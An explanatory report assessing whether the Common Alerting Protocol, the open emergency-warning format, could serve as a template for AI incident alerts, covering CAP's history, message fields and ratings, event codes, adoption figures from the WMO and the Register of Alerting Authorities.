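# The Common Alerting Protocol as a template for AI incident alerts

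## What the Common Alerting Protocol is and what an AI alert would have to do

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is an open format for emergency warnings that both people and computers can read. OASIS, a non-profit consortium that develops technical standards, publishes it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has adopted it as an international Recommendation. CAP is meant for every kind of hazard. *The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP)*, a page from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), lists weather, earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanoes, public health crises and power outages.

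Suppose a fire at a factory threatens to set off a major explosion. The officer in charge opens a web page on a laptop, draws the danger zone on a map, types in what people should do and sends one CAP message. Television stations turn it into a caption, radio and telephone systems read it out in a synthetic voice, and the sirens nearby sound the right signal. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) includes both the sending and the delivery among the scenarios that guided its design. People who get the same warning through several channels are more likely to believe it and act.

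The American public warning system follows this plan. *AWARE* (2025), a paper on warning people who are offline, describes a federal hub that receives CAP messages from authorised senders and passes them to mobile phones, broadcasters and weather radio.

### Origin and versions

On 27 March 1994 a tornado killed 20 worshippers at a church in northern Alabama. Forecasters had issued a warning 12 minutes earlier and broadcasters had carried it, but nobody in or near the church received it. *Effective Disaster Warnings* (2000), a report by the US National Science and Technology Council, lists this among several cases in which a timely warning never reached the people in danger. In Spencer, South Dakota, in 1998, a storm cut the power to the sirens, and six people died.

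The council wanted a standard method for collecting warnings of every type and feeding them automatically into many delivery systems. It also listed 22 items that a universal digital warning might need, including the originator, the severity of the event, its probability and the protective action to take.

In 2001, an informal internet group of more than 130 emergency managers and specialists in information technology and telecommunications took up the recommendation. According to Botterell's 2006 conference paper, *The Common Alerting Protocol*, some were current or former officials frustrated by trying to fix warning problems from inside government. Their drafts went through field trials in Virginia and California in 2002 and 2003. Botterell then edited the draft for public comment, OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol, v. 0.9* (2003). OASIS adopted version 1.0 in April 2004, almost three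 and a half years after the council's report.

International adoption lagged behind each later version. OASIS adopted CAP 1.1 in October 2005, and the ITU approved its equivalent, Recommendation X.1303, ITU's *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.1)* (2007), about two years later, on 13 September 2007. CAP 1.2, the current version, became an OASIS standard on 1 July 2010. Although it was a minor release that dealt with users' comments, ITU's *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.2)* (2014), or X.1303 bis, did not follow until 1 March 2014, almost four years later.

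Part of the second delay may have been technical. The ITU's text includes a compact binary version, and the changes between 1.1 and 1.2 made the old binary specification incompatible. In November 2010 an ITU rapporteur was already looking for experts to revise it, and Rutkowski forwarded that request to OASIS in *updating X.1303*. The message does not explain the three years that followed.

How much these delays would matter for AI depends on whether an AI alert would need a change to the standard. ITU Recommendations are voluntary, and countries did not have to wait for one before using CAP. When OASIS (2010) announced version 1.2 that August, Canada and the United States had already adopted profiles, which are agreed sets of extra rules and codes that fit CAP to one country or use without changing the standard. The agencies concerned could add a list of AI event codes to a profile as soon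 as they agreed on it, but a new required field would mean changing the standard, which could take years, judging by CAP's history.

### What a message format does

CAP standardises only the writing of a warning, which is one of five steps needed for the warning to do any good. Someone also has to detect the danger, judge whether it calls for a warning, and transmit the message, and then the people who receive it have to act.

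CAP relies on sensors, forecasters, police officers or passers-by to detect emergencies. In one of OASIS's scenarios, tsunami sensors on a beach generate CAP messages automatically. But the format doesn't make the sensors more accurate, and a sensor that misses the wave sends no message.

Judgement is the step at which the factory officer decides that an explosion is likely enough to justify emptying half a mile of streets. CAP requires the sender to rate the event's urgency, severity and certainty, which lets readers see the judgement but gives the sender much less help in reaching it. Botterell observed that people in authority are tempted to claim more certainty than the facts support, and that all-or-nothing warning systems make this worse, because officials hold a warning back until they know more and then send it too late. Tornado forecasters have radar and decades of records, yet the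 council's report put the average accuracy of their warnings in 1993–1999 at about 58 percent, with about nine minutes' notice. An engineer who sees an AI model doing something alarming has far less to go on, so this is probably the hardest step for an AI warning system.

CAP deliberately leaves out transmission. OASIS says that it "does not address any particular application or telecommunications method". *Leveraging the Common Alerting Protocol and Cell Broadcast Technology* (Gray, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes CAP, which covers the content of the message, from a separate service such as Cell Broadcast, which carries it to every phone in an area within seconds. Botterell also counted this flexibility as a shortcoming, because each system then has to work out its own delivery arrangements, which involve budgets, local control and which organisation is responsible.

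Trust in the sender is a similar problem. A digital signature can show that someone altered a message in transit, but not that the signer has the authority to order an evacuation, so somebody has to keep a list of who does. For weather and related hazards, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the ITU have built the Register of Alerting Authorities. Issuers of AI alerts would need their own register or a place on an existing one.

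The council's report divides the public's response to a warning into seven parts: perceiving it, understanding it, believing it, confirming it from another source, seeing that it applies to oneself, deciding what to do, and acting. A good format makes the warning easier to understand, and sending the same content on several channels makes it easier to confirm. The other parts depend mostly on the recipients and what they learned beforehand.

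CAP would help with AI warnings only if writing the messages were a bottleneck. If nobody notices the danger, or the company that notices it has no duty to tell anyone, a shared format would not help.

### Incidents, hazards, alerts and reports

The most widely used definitions of what such a message would be about come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

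- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not done so. Near misses therefore count as hazards. An AI disaster, the most severe category, is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The definitions have held up reasonably well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) uses a very similar list of harms to define an AI incident.

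Whether an event is an incident or a hazard does not determine when to send an alert. The incident category is very broad, and Perset and Aranda's examples include training a model on proprietary information in breach of copyright. That may matter a great deal to the copyright holder, but nobody needs to be alerted within minutes. A hazard can be far more urgent. If a company discovers intruders copying the weights of its most capable model, the numbers that make the model work, no one has been harmed yet. The theft is therefore at most a hazard, but the time to warn people is before it becomes an incident. CAP can handle both cases because a message can describe an event that is either anticipated or under way.

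An alert is a short message meant to get someone to act or pay attention now. An incident report is a fuller record of what happened, which goes to an authority or a database, often days later. An alert that arrives two days late has usually failed, even though readers could still learn from a report that late. The same event can call for both, and the first few facts will overlap, but the report also needs causes, system details and lessons that nobody has in the first hour.

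The OECD's own monitoring counts as reporting rather than alerting. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. It picks out between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards daily, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which gives both figures. The monitor processes events that are one to four days old, to give the press time to cover them. This delay is sensible for a database but too long for emergency alerts.

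Given the daily count, an alert system also could not forward everything that meets the OECD definitions. The council's report found that people warned of dangers that never reach them start to ignore warnings and may switch off the device that delivers them.

### Three routes for an AI alert

An AI alert could travel from a company to a government, from one government to another, or from a government to the public. The case for using CAP is stronger for some of these routes than for others.

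AI companies will often be the first to know about an incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that an AI provider quickly notify a government agency once it discovers an incident, with phone lines open around the clock for emergencies, and that the agency then coordinate containment if necessary. One of its models is nuclear power, where a US plant has between 1 and 24 hours to notify the regulator, depending on the event's severity. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) instead draws on CRITIC, a system the United States established in 1959 to quickly report urgent national security threats to top officials, including the President. Adapting it to dangerous AI capabilities would mean letting government contractors, as well as agencies, write such messages.

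CAP's main advantage matters little on this route. Botterell describes the problem CAP solves as many-to-many, with many senders trying to reach many delivery systems. A few AI companies calling one agency do not have that problem, and the duty officer can ask questions over the phone. A structured message would become worthwhile if the agency had to pass the news on quickly to others.

Alerts between governments would involve more senders, receivers and languages. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (July 2026) proposes an early warning system for frontier AI in which bodies such as the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute would coordinate within their own jurisdictions, linked by mutual-recognition agreements and a shared reporting schema. The system would begin as a voluntary pilot. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) considers when an incident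 should go to the international level, and its references include the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and the International Health Regulations. A common format would clearly be useful for alerts between governments, though much of their content would be confidential. CAP lets a sender restrict who receives a message, but its design grew out of public warning.

An AI alert would reach the public through the channels CAP already serves, where warnings about failing or hostile software would not be entirely new. The council's report listed computer viruses, along with terrorism and chemical spills, among the man-made hazards that call for rapid notification. It also noted that liability makes it difficult for private companies to issue public warnings, which is why official ones come from government. If the same holds for AI, a company's warning would have to go through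 an agency before reaching people's phones.

It is less clear what the public would need to hear about AI in particular. If an AI system causes a blackout, residents need to know about the blackout, which existing alerts can cover. They need to know the cause only if it changes what they should do, for instance if they should stop using a certain product or distrust certain phone calls.

No one seems to have examined whether CAP, or just its ratings for urgency, severity and certainty, could carry AI alerts along any of these routes. Repeated searches of the web and research preprints, most recently in December 2026, found no published proposal to use CAP for AI incidents, though they did not cover news outlets. Any answer therefore has to be inferred from how CAP works elsewhere and what people want AI alerts to do.

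The nearest published idea is to use AI to deliver alerts, rather than to issue alerts about AI. Christian's *Voluntary services have an increasing role in the dissemination of emergency alerts* includes AI assistants among the newer services through which official CAP alerts could reach people. A closer precedent comes from server monitoring. Botterell reports that by 2006 a firm that monitored web servers was using CAP messages to tell its subscribers when their machines malfunctioned. An AI model's dangerous behavior, however, may be harder to detect and describe than a server crash.

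## How a CAP message is built: evidence from the standard

A CAP message is a short file in XML, a notation that puts each piece of information between named tags. A program can find the expiry time or the danger zone by its tag, without interpreting the sentences around it. OASIS divides the file into four kinds of block. The outer alert block identifies the message and its sender. It can contain one or more info blocks, which describe the event. An info block can contain resource blocks, which attach files such as maps or recordings, and area blocks, which give the location.

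| Block | Required fields | Main optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| alert | identifier, sender, time sent, status, message type, scope | references to earlier messages, incident names, restriction, addresses, note |
| info | category, event, urgency, severity, certainty | language, headline, description, instruction, response type, event code, parameter, onset and expiry times |
| resource | description of the file, file type | link, size, the file itself, checksum |
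| area | description in words | polygon, circle, geographic code, altitude |

Only the alert block is required. An acknowledgement or cancellation can consist of that block alone, but a first alert should normally include at least one info block.

An ordinary alert therefore needs eleven fields, and none of them contains instructions for the reader. The headline, description and instruction are all optional. ITU lists completeness among CAP's design principles, but this means only that the format should have a place for everything an effective warning needs. A sender can omit most of it and still produce a valid message. OASIS's *Example Practices* (2013), a guidance note for people who write CAP alerts, advises them to make instructions actionable and never to put essential information in a linked file, because the reader may not be able to fetch it.

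The category comes from a fixed list of twelve: geophysical, meteorological, safety, security, rescue, fire, health, environmental, transport, infrastructure, CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats) and other. A message can have several categories. Computing has no category of its own, so an alert about an AI system would have to go under infrastructure, security or other, depending on what the system was doing. The event field, by contrast, is free text.

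### Urgency, severity and certainty

Each of the three ratings has five possible values, listed in the columns below. The ratings are independent, so a message can combine any value from one column with any value from the others.

| Urgency | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: act now | Extreme: extraordinary threat to life or property | Observed: has happened or is under way |
| Expected: act soon, within the next hour | Severe: significant threat to life or property | Likely: probability above about 50% |
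| Future: act in the near future | Moderate: possible threat to life or property | Possible: probability of about 50% or less |
| Past: no further need to act | Minor: minimal or no known threat to life or property | Unlikely: probability close to zero |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Two sample messages in the OASIS standard show why CAP rates urgency, severity and certainty separately. One warns people to take cover from a severe thunderstorm that radar has detected over Alpine County, California, and is rated Immediate, Severe and Observed. The other reports a magnitude 3.4 earthquake near Brawley, California, and is rated Past, Minor and Observed. The senders are equally sure of both events, but only the storm calls for action. A third sample, about a child abduction, has the same urgency and severity as the storm but a certainty of Likely.

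A single danger level would hide these differences and would probably place a certain but trivial event and a doubtful but deadly one together in the middle. With three ratings, each recipient can apply a different rule. A hospital might want to hear about any extreme threat, however doubtful, while a phone network passes on only alerts that clear a threshold on all three ratings, as the American one does. The standard gives no formula for combining the ratings and says only that together they distinguish more emphatic messages from less emphatic ones.

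The definitions suit storms better than they suit some other dangers. "Possible" covers everything from just above zero to about 50%, so a 2% chance and a 45% chance get the same rating. This is tolerable for hail, but for a catastrophe the difference matters a great deal, and the sender would have to give the number elsewhere in the message. The urgency ratings are similarly coarse, since anything that can wait more than an hour is "Future", whether the deadline is tonight or next week.

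Severity is the worst fit for AI, because it measures only threats to life or property. The OECD's definition of an AI incident also covers violations of human rights and disruption of critical infrastructure. Read literally, CAP's definitions would classify a huge violation of privacy as Minor if it endangered nobody's life or property. CAP also defines Moderate severity as a "possible" threat, which brings in probability even though certainty has its own scale. One sender might therefore lower the severity because the event is doubtful, while another lowers only the certainty.

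It can also be unclear what the certainty rating applies to. When thieves copy a model's weights, the theft may be certain but the harm that follows only possible. OASIS allows several info blocks in one message for different levels of probability or intensity, so the sender could rate the theft and the harm separately. But if two blocks in the same language cover overlapping areas, the later block may add to the earlier one but not override it. Two blocks about the same stolen file would nearly always overlap, so the sender would have to make clear that they describe different events.

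In its 2013 guidance, OASIS advises senders to rate the specific event, not its type. The US weather agency, for example, has used its "Special Weather Statement" for light snow, thunderstorms and strong winds, which call for different ratings. OASIS also warns recipients against treating Unknown as minimal, since an event with extreme severity and unknown certainty could still be a disaster. This may be the most useful advice in the guidance for AI, because Unknown will often be the honest answer in the first hour of an AI incident, and CAP accepts it for all three ratings.

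### From first alert to cancellation

The message type shows how a message relates to earlier ones. An Alert gives the initial information. An Update replaces one or more earlier messages, and a Cancel withdraws them. A recipient can reply with an Ack to confirm that it has received and accepted a message, or with an Error to reject it. An Error should give the reason for the rejection in the note field.

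These later messages refer to earlier ones by sender, identifier and time sent. The earthquake sample is an Update that replaces a message sent 26 minutes before and adds that a seismologist has reviewed the event. This pattern would suit AI incidents well, because the people involved could immediately send what they knew and correct it after someone had looked at the logs. One weakness is that the references field is technically optional even for an Update or a Cancel, so checking software would not catch a cancellation that failed to identify the message it cancelled.

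OASIS includes a false alarm among the scenarios that guided CAP's design. Officials notice that they have sent an inaccurate warning, so they issue a Cancel message that refers to it. Telephone systems stop dialling, broadcasters carry the cancellation, and highway signs return to normal. People who have already left home and switched off the radio will need to hear about the cancellation some other way.

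A Cancel withdraws an earlier message but doesn't announce that the danger has passed. For that, version 1.2 added AllClear to the response types, which are optional codes for what readers should do. The other codes are Shelter, Evacuate, Prepare, Execute (carry out a plan made in advance), Avoid, Monitor, Assess and None. Most of them make sense only if the danger is in a place people can leave or hide from. To tell people to stop using software, a sender would probably choose Avoid and explain the rest in the instruction. Execute might work better for alerts between a company and an agency that had rehearsed a response together.

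The sender can also give an alert an expiry time, so that recipients know when the information goes out of date. This field is optional too, and without it each recipient decides when to drop the message. The thunderstorm warning expires after about an hour. It is much harder to say when an alert about a dangerous model should expire, and recipients would probably choose different times.

A separate status field distinguishes drills from emergencies. Actual means that all the intended recipients should act. Exercise is for designated participants in a drill, and the note field should identify the drill. Test is for technical checks that everyone should disregard, System is for the alert network's internal functions, and Draft marks a template that nobody should act on yet. AI companies and governments could therefore rehearse over the same channel that they would use in an emergency, but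 they would need to select the right status each time, and selecting the wrong one has caused some well-known false alarms.

### Who may read it, and who sent it

Every message has one of three scopes. Public messages are for anyone. Restricted messages are for people with a known operational need, and the sender describes the rule in a restriction field. Private messages go only to the addresses the sender lists.

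An alert about stolen weights or an unpatched weakness would need one of the last two scopes. But the scope is only a label and does not keep a message secret. Version 1.1 provided for encryption within the message, but OASIS removed that provision from the draft of version 1.2 in March 2010, four months before adopting the new version. The ITU's parallel text is supposed to be technically equivalent, yet it still lists compatibility with encryption among CAP's capabilities. Either way, senders of confidential alerts have to protect the channel that carries them.

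The restriction field is free text, so software cannot reliably work out who is allowed to read the message. OASIS therefore advises that any service collecting alerts for the public should ignore messages that contain a restriction. This seems sensible, but it works only if every such service follows the advice. An AI alert network would be safer if its restricted messages never entered a public feed.

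The rule on digital signatures also favours delivery over security. A sender may sign a message, but a receiver that cannot verify the signature must not reject the message for that reason. It must continue processing the message and should tell the user that it could not validate the signature. OASIS does not explain the rule, but it is probably meant to ensure that a siren controller with outdated software still sounds the siren.

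This rule is probably right for tornado warnings, because an unnecessary hour in a shelter does far less harm than a missed tornado. A forged AI alert could do more damage. If it persuaded hospitals or banks to switch off a system they depend on, the forger would have caused an outage without attacking the system. But the rule protects only messages whose signatures a receiver cannot check, and does not require anyone to trust a signature they have found to be false. A network for AI alerts could also control who connects to it, but it would have to do so outside CAP.

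### What senders can add

The CAP schema, a set of rules that software uses to check whether a message is valid, lists every permitted value for the category and the three ratings. It also allows no new fields apart from the signature. A message with the category "AI" or the severity "Catastrophic" would fail the check, and a receiver could discard it.

Additions have to go into open slots, the most important of which are the event code and the parameter. Each slot pairs the name of a list or quantity with an entry. In the thunderstorm sample, the event code pairs SAME, the older American coding system for weather radio, with SVR, the entry for a severe thunderstorm. The earthquake sample uses parameters for magnitude, depth and measurement quality. An AI profile could use the same slots for a type of incident, the name of a model or a case number, and the message would still be valid everywhere.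 But a receiver that wasn't set up to recognize the list could only display the entry.

The sender writes one info block for each language and labels it with a language code. If the label is missing, the receiver must assume American English, whatever language the text is in. The format also cannot check translations. In OASIS's sample child abduction alert, which is in English and Spanish, the Spanish version describes the missing boy's red shorts as *cortocircuitos rojos*, which means red electrical short circuits. According to OASIS, Canada's environment ministry pays professional translators for its alerts.

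AI incidents often have no particular location, and CAP does not require one. The area block is optional, and a sender who includes it only has to describe the area in words. Polygons, circles and postal codes are also optional. For dangers that cover the whole planet, such as some kinds of space weather, OASIS recommends a polygon with corners at the limits of latitude and longitude.

CAP alerts are harder to target at people who share something other than a location. CAP's design lets delivery systems work out whether a phone is inside an alert's polygon. The only standard field for any other audience, such as the users of a certain chatbot, is a free-text description that software cannot act on. A company that wanted to warn its customers would do better to use its own app.

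The compact binary encoding is much less important here. Software can convert between it and the XML version without loss. It saves space by replacing tags and words with short codes. For example, a severity of Severe takes 27 characters in XML, including the tags, but three bits are enough to encode any of the five possible severity values. The smaller size helps on a slow satellite link, but most AI alerts would travel between offices with good connections, so the encoding would matter mainly if the incident had taken those connections down.

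### An alert about a general threat

The closest thing to an AI alert in the standard is its first sample message, which concerns terrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security used to publish a colour-coded threat level under the Homeland Security Advisory System. In the sample, dated 2 April 2003, the department raises the level to orange, or high, because of intelligence "which may indicate a heightened threat of terrorism". OASIS describes all its samples as speculative, so this one illustrates the format rather than recording a real alert.

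The standard's Homeland Security example has the event "Homeland Security Advisory System Update" and the category Security. Its urgency is Immediate, its severity is Severe and its certainty is Likely. The area is described only in words, as "U.S. nationwide and interests worldwide", with no polygon, and a parameter holds the colour of the threat level. Like many conceivable AI alerts, the message concerns a danger with no known place or time, caused by people who want to avoid detection.

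CAP can evidently carry such a message, but the sample is a weak warning. Its certainty is rated Likely, which means a probability above about 50%, but the intelligence is described only as possibly indicating a heightened threat. It is unclear whether the rating refers to an attack or to the threat being higher than before. The urgency is Immediate, yet the instruction is for federal departments to consider protective measures under their existing plans. The message is addressed to the public but includes no action for them to take, and it has no expiry time.

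None of this breaks the standard's rules. Anyone who wants to issue general alerts about AI should probably treat this sample as a caution, because a message such as "AI threat level raised to orange" would be just as valid and just as hard to act on. But the format makes some of the vagueness easy to spot, because a reader can compare the word "Likely" with the description and see that they don't match, which would be harder with a colour alone.

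### The Event Terms List

Free text in the event field lets each authority use words its public knows, but makes messages hard to compare. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center, which the American Red Cross hosts, complained that it could not quickly tell whether alerts from different countries were about the same kind of event. One service's "bushfire emergency" may correspond to another's "red flag warning". OASIS published the *Event Terms List Version 1.0* (2021) in response.

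The committee asks senders to keep their own term in the event field and add a standard code beside it. It chose not to require common terms, reasoning that authorities had spent years teaching their audiences the existing ones. The code for an earthquake is OET-069, whether the sender writes "earthquake" or "terremoto". The codes run from OET-000, which means "other", to OET-226.

Senders must also state which version of the list they are using. An earlier edition, OASIS's *Event Terms List for Use with the Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2020), had different codes, which the committee no longer supports. If the first edition of a list of AI events is published before its codes have settled, some systems may keep using the old ones.

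OASIS published the draft of version 2.0, *Event Terms List* (2025), on 1 October. It keeps the existing codes and proposes more than a hundred new terms, which will receive codes from 227 upwards once the list is final. Neither version has a term for AI. The closest existing terms are "cybercrime threat" (OET-051) and "internet service issue" (OET-116), and the draft adds "data breach" and "malware issue". Some AI incidents would fit under broader terms, such as "product safety issue" (OET-149), or under terms for their effects, such as "power outage" (OET-147). For the rest, the sender would have to use "other" and could then ask the committee to add a term.

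The new terms are not yet official. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on Emergency Management TC's Event Terms List* (2025) set a deadline of 6 February 2026 for public comments on the draft. A search in December 2026 found no final version. The draft gives no timetable because the work depends on when volunteers are available.

"Data breach" and "malware issue" both came from an earlier UN review of hazards, which suggests one way AI could be added to the list. The UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC) followed that review with *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025). The update describes each hazard in a standard profile, and the final version has 281 profiles, according to UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025).

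AI does not appear to be one of the 281 hazards. The cyber profiles cover malware, data breaches, cyberbullying, advanced persistent threats (intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time), denial of service, supply chain attacks and social engineering. The only other technological hazard that UNDRR and ISC report adding in 2025 is tunnel failure. The update also removed the separate profile for misconfigured software, in a reorganisation that produced four new profiles, all about attacks. Software that causes harm without an attacker is now harder to classify than in the previous edition.

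To qualify for a profile, a hazard must be able to affect a community, have measurable components in space and time, and be something people can prepare for and respond to. Particular AI failures could probably meet these tests, since malware does. AI in general might not, because the project leaves out complex human activities where it is hard to identify a limited set of hazards. But UNDRR and ISC recommend that future reviews look harder for emerging hazards.

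Under its rules for the Event Terms List, OASIS rejects "terrorism", because it is an ideology rather than something that happens at a given time and place, but accepts "terrorist incident". It rejects colours on their own, such as "red", for similar reasons. By analogy, OASIS would reject "artificial intelligence" and might well accept "AI incident". But "AI incident" is so broad that a receiver would learn very little from a code for it, so a handful of narrower terms would be more useful.

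The lack of an AI term in the general event code list is inconvenient but hardly a reason to reject CAP, because AI agencies don't have to wait for the committee to add one. A message can contain event codes from several lists at once, and OASIS invites specialist communities to publish their own lists for details that the general one leaves out. AI agencies could send each code from their own list with the closest general code, or with OET-000.

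### What the standard leaves to senders

The standard is good evidence of what a CAP message can express. An alert about an AI system could have a free-text event, three ratings, a code from a specialist list, a restricted scope and no location, and compliant software would accept it. This suggests that AI alerts would not need a new version of CAP unless their senders insisted on a new category or a different severity scale.

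The standard's text is much weaker evidence of how people will use the fields. OASIS acknowledges that CAP's flexibility can make messages vary considerably between systems. Authorities are supposed to list every category that applies to an event, but OASIS found that they often list only the one that matches their own job, so one agency may label a volcanic ash alert Health and another may label it Met. The committee also reclassified "cybercrime threat", which was under Safety and Security in 2021 and is under Security and Infrastructure in the OASIS draft.

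Most of these disagreements are about hazards that agencies have described for decades. Issuers of AI alerts would be new to the work and have few past cases to compare with, so their ratings would probably vary more, at least at first.

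## How many countries use CAP: evidence from adoption counts

Most national weather services can now write CAP messages, but only about a third regularly share them internationally. The best counts come from WMO, the UN agency for weather, climate and water. Its *Early Warnings for All in Focus* (2025) reports that by June 2025, 63% of WMO members had built the capacity to issue CAP alerts, another 20% were developing or testing it, and 17% had not started.

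WMO also measured how many weather services share CAP alerts through the Severe Weather Information Centre (SWIC), its global website for official warnings. About 34% did so consistently, 23% shared some alerts but fell below a threshold, and 43% shared none. If these are percentages of the 193 members that WMO (2025) counted that October, about 122 services could issue CAP alerts and about 66 shared them consistently.

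### Capacity and regular use

The gap between having CAP and using it varies enormously by region.

| WMO region | Capacity built | In development | Not started | Regular sharing | Some sharing | No alerts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 85% | 11% | 4% | 6% | 49% | 45% |
| Asia | 41% | 21% | 38% | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| South America | 58% | 25% | 17% | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| North and Central America and the Caribbean | 45% | 41% | 14% | 27% | 23% | 50% |
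| South-West Pacific | 23% | 50% | 27% | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Europe | 82% | 6% | 12% | 74% | 4% | 22% |
| World | 63% | 20% | 17% | 34% | 23% | 43% |

Africa is slightly ahead of Europe on capacity, but European services are about twelve times as likely to share alerts regularly, partly because many African services are new to CAP. WMO began a fast-track programme in Africa that combines expert advice, training and help from neighbouring countries. WMO also gives services the CAP Composer, a free program for writing and sending alerts that it developed in 2024 with NORCAP, a Norwegian humanitarian organisation that supplies experts. Chad, South Sudan and Seychelles have used the program to publish their first CAP alerts.

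Alert numbers were still low in the programme's early days. According to WMO's *The Common Alerting Protocol, Milestones of Early Warnings for All* (2025), 18 African countries had started issuing alerts with the CAP Composer, and their alerts rose twentyfold, from 22 in 2023 to 456 in 2024. The 2024 total still averages only about 25 alerts per country, or one every two weeks. In October 2025 WMO was still helping another fifteen African services to adopt CAP. That is roughly twice the number left out of the 85% figure, so some services may have reported having the capacity before they were ready.

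In Europe, most of the regular sharing of CAP messages goes through two regional hubs, MeteoAlarm and a Russian counterpart, Meteoalert. MeteoAlarm started in 2006. Gray and colleagues write that national authorities send it their CAP messages and it passes them on to companies such as Google, Apple and AccuWeather, which show them in phone notifications, maps and weather apps. A European forecaster who doesn't send a CAP message therefore loses a large audience, which is probably a stronger incentive to use CAP than training.

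Both sets of figures come from WMO's monitoring system. Members report their own capacity, while the sharing figures depend on what arrives at SWIC. The sharing figures are harder to inflate, but WMO's chart does not include a definition of the threshold. If it is a minimum number of messages, a country with calm weather could fall below it while using CAP for every warning it issues.

The categories also aren't always successive stages. In Asia, 50% of services shared at least some alerts but only 41% had finished building capacity, so some must have sent alerts while still developing their systems. In Africa, at least 30% of services had the capacity but shared nothing. WMO also says SWIC carries warnings from more than 130 members, but its chart implies about 110. The higher number may include services that had shared alerts at some point but not in the period the chart covers.

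WMO's CAP charts also have no category for missing data, even though WMO had no data from 13% of members on whether they provide early warning services at all. It is unclear whether WMO counted members that did not answer as "not started" or left them out.

There seems to be no newer count. WMO's *Monitoring*, a web page on members' progress, gives the same 63% figure. It also reports a 26% increase since 2021 in members that sustain their use of CAP. If this is a relative increase to 34%, the share was about 27% in 2021 and has grown slowly. If WMO means percentage points, the share was about 8% and has quadrupled.

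The available 2026 figures count multi-hazard early warning systems, not CAP adoption. Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026) gives the latest UN count: 136 countries, or 70%, report having such a system, 17 more than in March 2025. A country can have one without using CAP, and the two measures rank regions quite differently. WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025) found that Asia-Pacific had the highest share of countries with a system, at 72%, even though Asia and the South-West Pacific have the lowest CAP capacity. Africa has the highest CAP capacity but had the least comprehensive systems. CAP capacity is therefore a poor guide to how well a country can warn its people.

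### What the counts miss

WMO counts weather and water services, so its figures can miss CAP alerts from police forces, health ministries, earthquake institutes and disaster agencies. In India, for example, the National Disaster Management Authority runs the main CAP platform, which brings the country's disaster-related agencies into one system. Gray and colleagues report that the platform covers all 36 states and union territories and has sent more than 68 billion text messages. India's weather service also uses CAP, so a count of weather services would include India whether or not the other agencies used it.

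Counting countries also gives India the same weight as Seychelles. A country can use CAP at home without sharing its messages through SWIC, so some of the 43% that share nothing there may still issue CAP alerts. The total volume is large, since the Red Cross's Alert Hub collects about 5 million CAP alerts every quarter, according to UNDRR's *Common Alerting Protocol as cornerstone for digital MHEWS*.

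A simple count of users doesn't show how much an office relies on CAP. The United States had a CAP profile by 2010, but in 2026 its National Weather Service was still writing warnings in an older format and then converting them to CAP. The older format, Valid Time Event Code (VTEC), is a compact line of codes that identifies a warning and gives its start and end times. Jungbluth (2026) explains in *Public Information Statement 26-62* that this two-step process limits the use of digital services, especially for map data.

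On 1 September 2026 the service proposed to make CAP its primary format for watches, warnings and advisories, and possibly to stop using VTEC. The change would affect warnings of tornadoes, hurricanes, floods, winter storms and tsunamis, among others. The service took initial comments until 21 September and asked users how long they would need to adapt. The proposal is a good sign for CAP, because an agency with a working alternative wants to rely mainly on it. It also shows that an old format can remain in use long after an agency adopts a new one, and that many users have to change their software before the agency can drop the old one.

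### The Register of Alerting Authorities

The public Register of Alerting Authorities, which WMO and ITU set up, lists the bodies that each country recognises as issuers of alerts. Dubuisson and Christian (2010), in *Administrative Procedure for Registering WMO Alerting Identifiers*, define an alerting authority as "an Organization perceived as having the power to issue alert messages". The definition is loose, but each country decides which of its organisations to list.

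Each WMO member has a Permanent Representative, usually the head of its weather service, who appoints editors to maintain the country's entries. According to WMO (2018), an entry contains the authority's name, the types of messages it may issue, the area it covers and the internet addresses where it publishes alerts. A country should have at least one entry and may have several. More than 150 members have updated their information since 2020, which is more than can issue CAP alerts.

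Every authority also gets a unique number to put in its CAP messages. Afghanistan's disaster management authority, for instance, has the number 2.49.0.0.4.1. The 2.49 stands for alerting, the first zero for WMO and the second for countries' authorities. The 4 is the UN's code for Afghanistan, and the last digit presumably identifies the authority within the country. Alert-Hub, a service that collects CAP alerts, includes the number and the authority's CAP feed in its list of sources.

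WMO checks messages against the Register before displaying them on SWIC. A number from the Register proves little by itself, because anyone could copy it from the public listing. A receiver is safer if it also accepts alerts only from the address in the authority's entry. Neither check verifies that the warning is correct.

It is less clear which hazards the Register is supposed to cover. In principle, it is open to hazards other than weather and water. Dubuisson and Christian's rules mention the type of emergency but do not limit it, and the Afghan entry shows that an authority need not be a weather service. WMO's *Register of Alerting Authorities*, a training page, advises Permanent Representatives that, because they represent the whole country, they should register all nationally recognised alerting authorities. But when WMO (2026) wrote to members in August asking for updated entries,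 it mentioned only meteorological, hydrological, climatological and relevant environmental hazards.

### What an AI authority would need

A national AI agency could probably join the Register without any change to the Register's rules. Its government would have to recognise it as an issuer of alerts for specified events, and the agency would then ask the country's Permanent Representative or editor to add an entry. The agency would also need a feed for its CAP messages. WMO does not have to approve each national authority, because a country receives its branch of numbers automatically once it has an editor.

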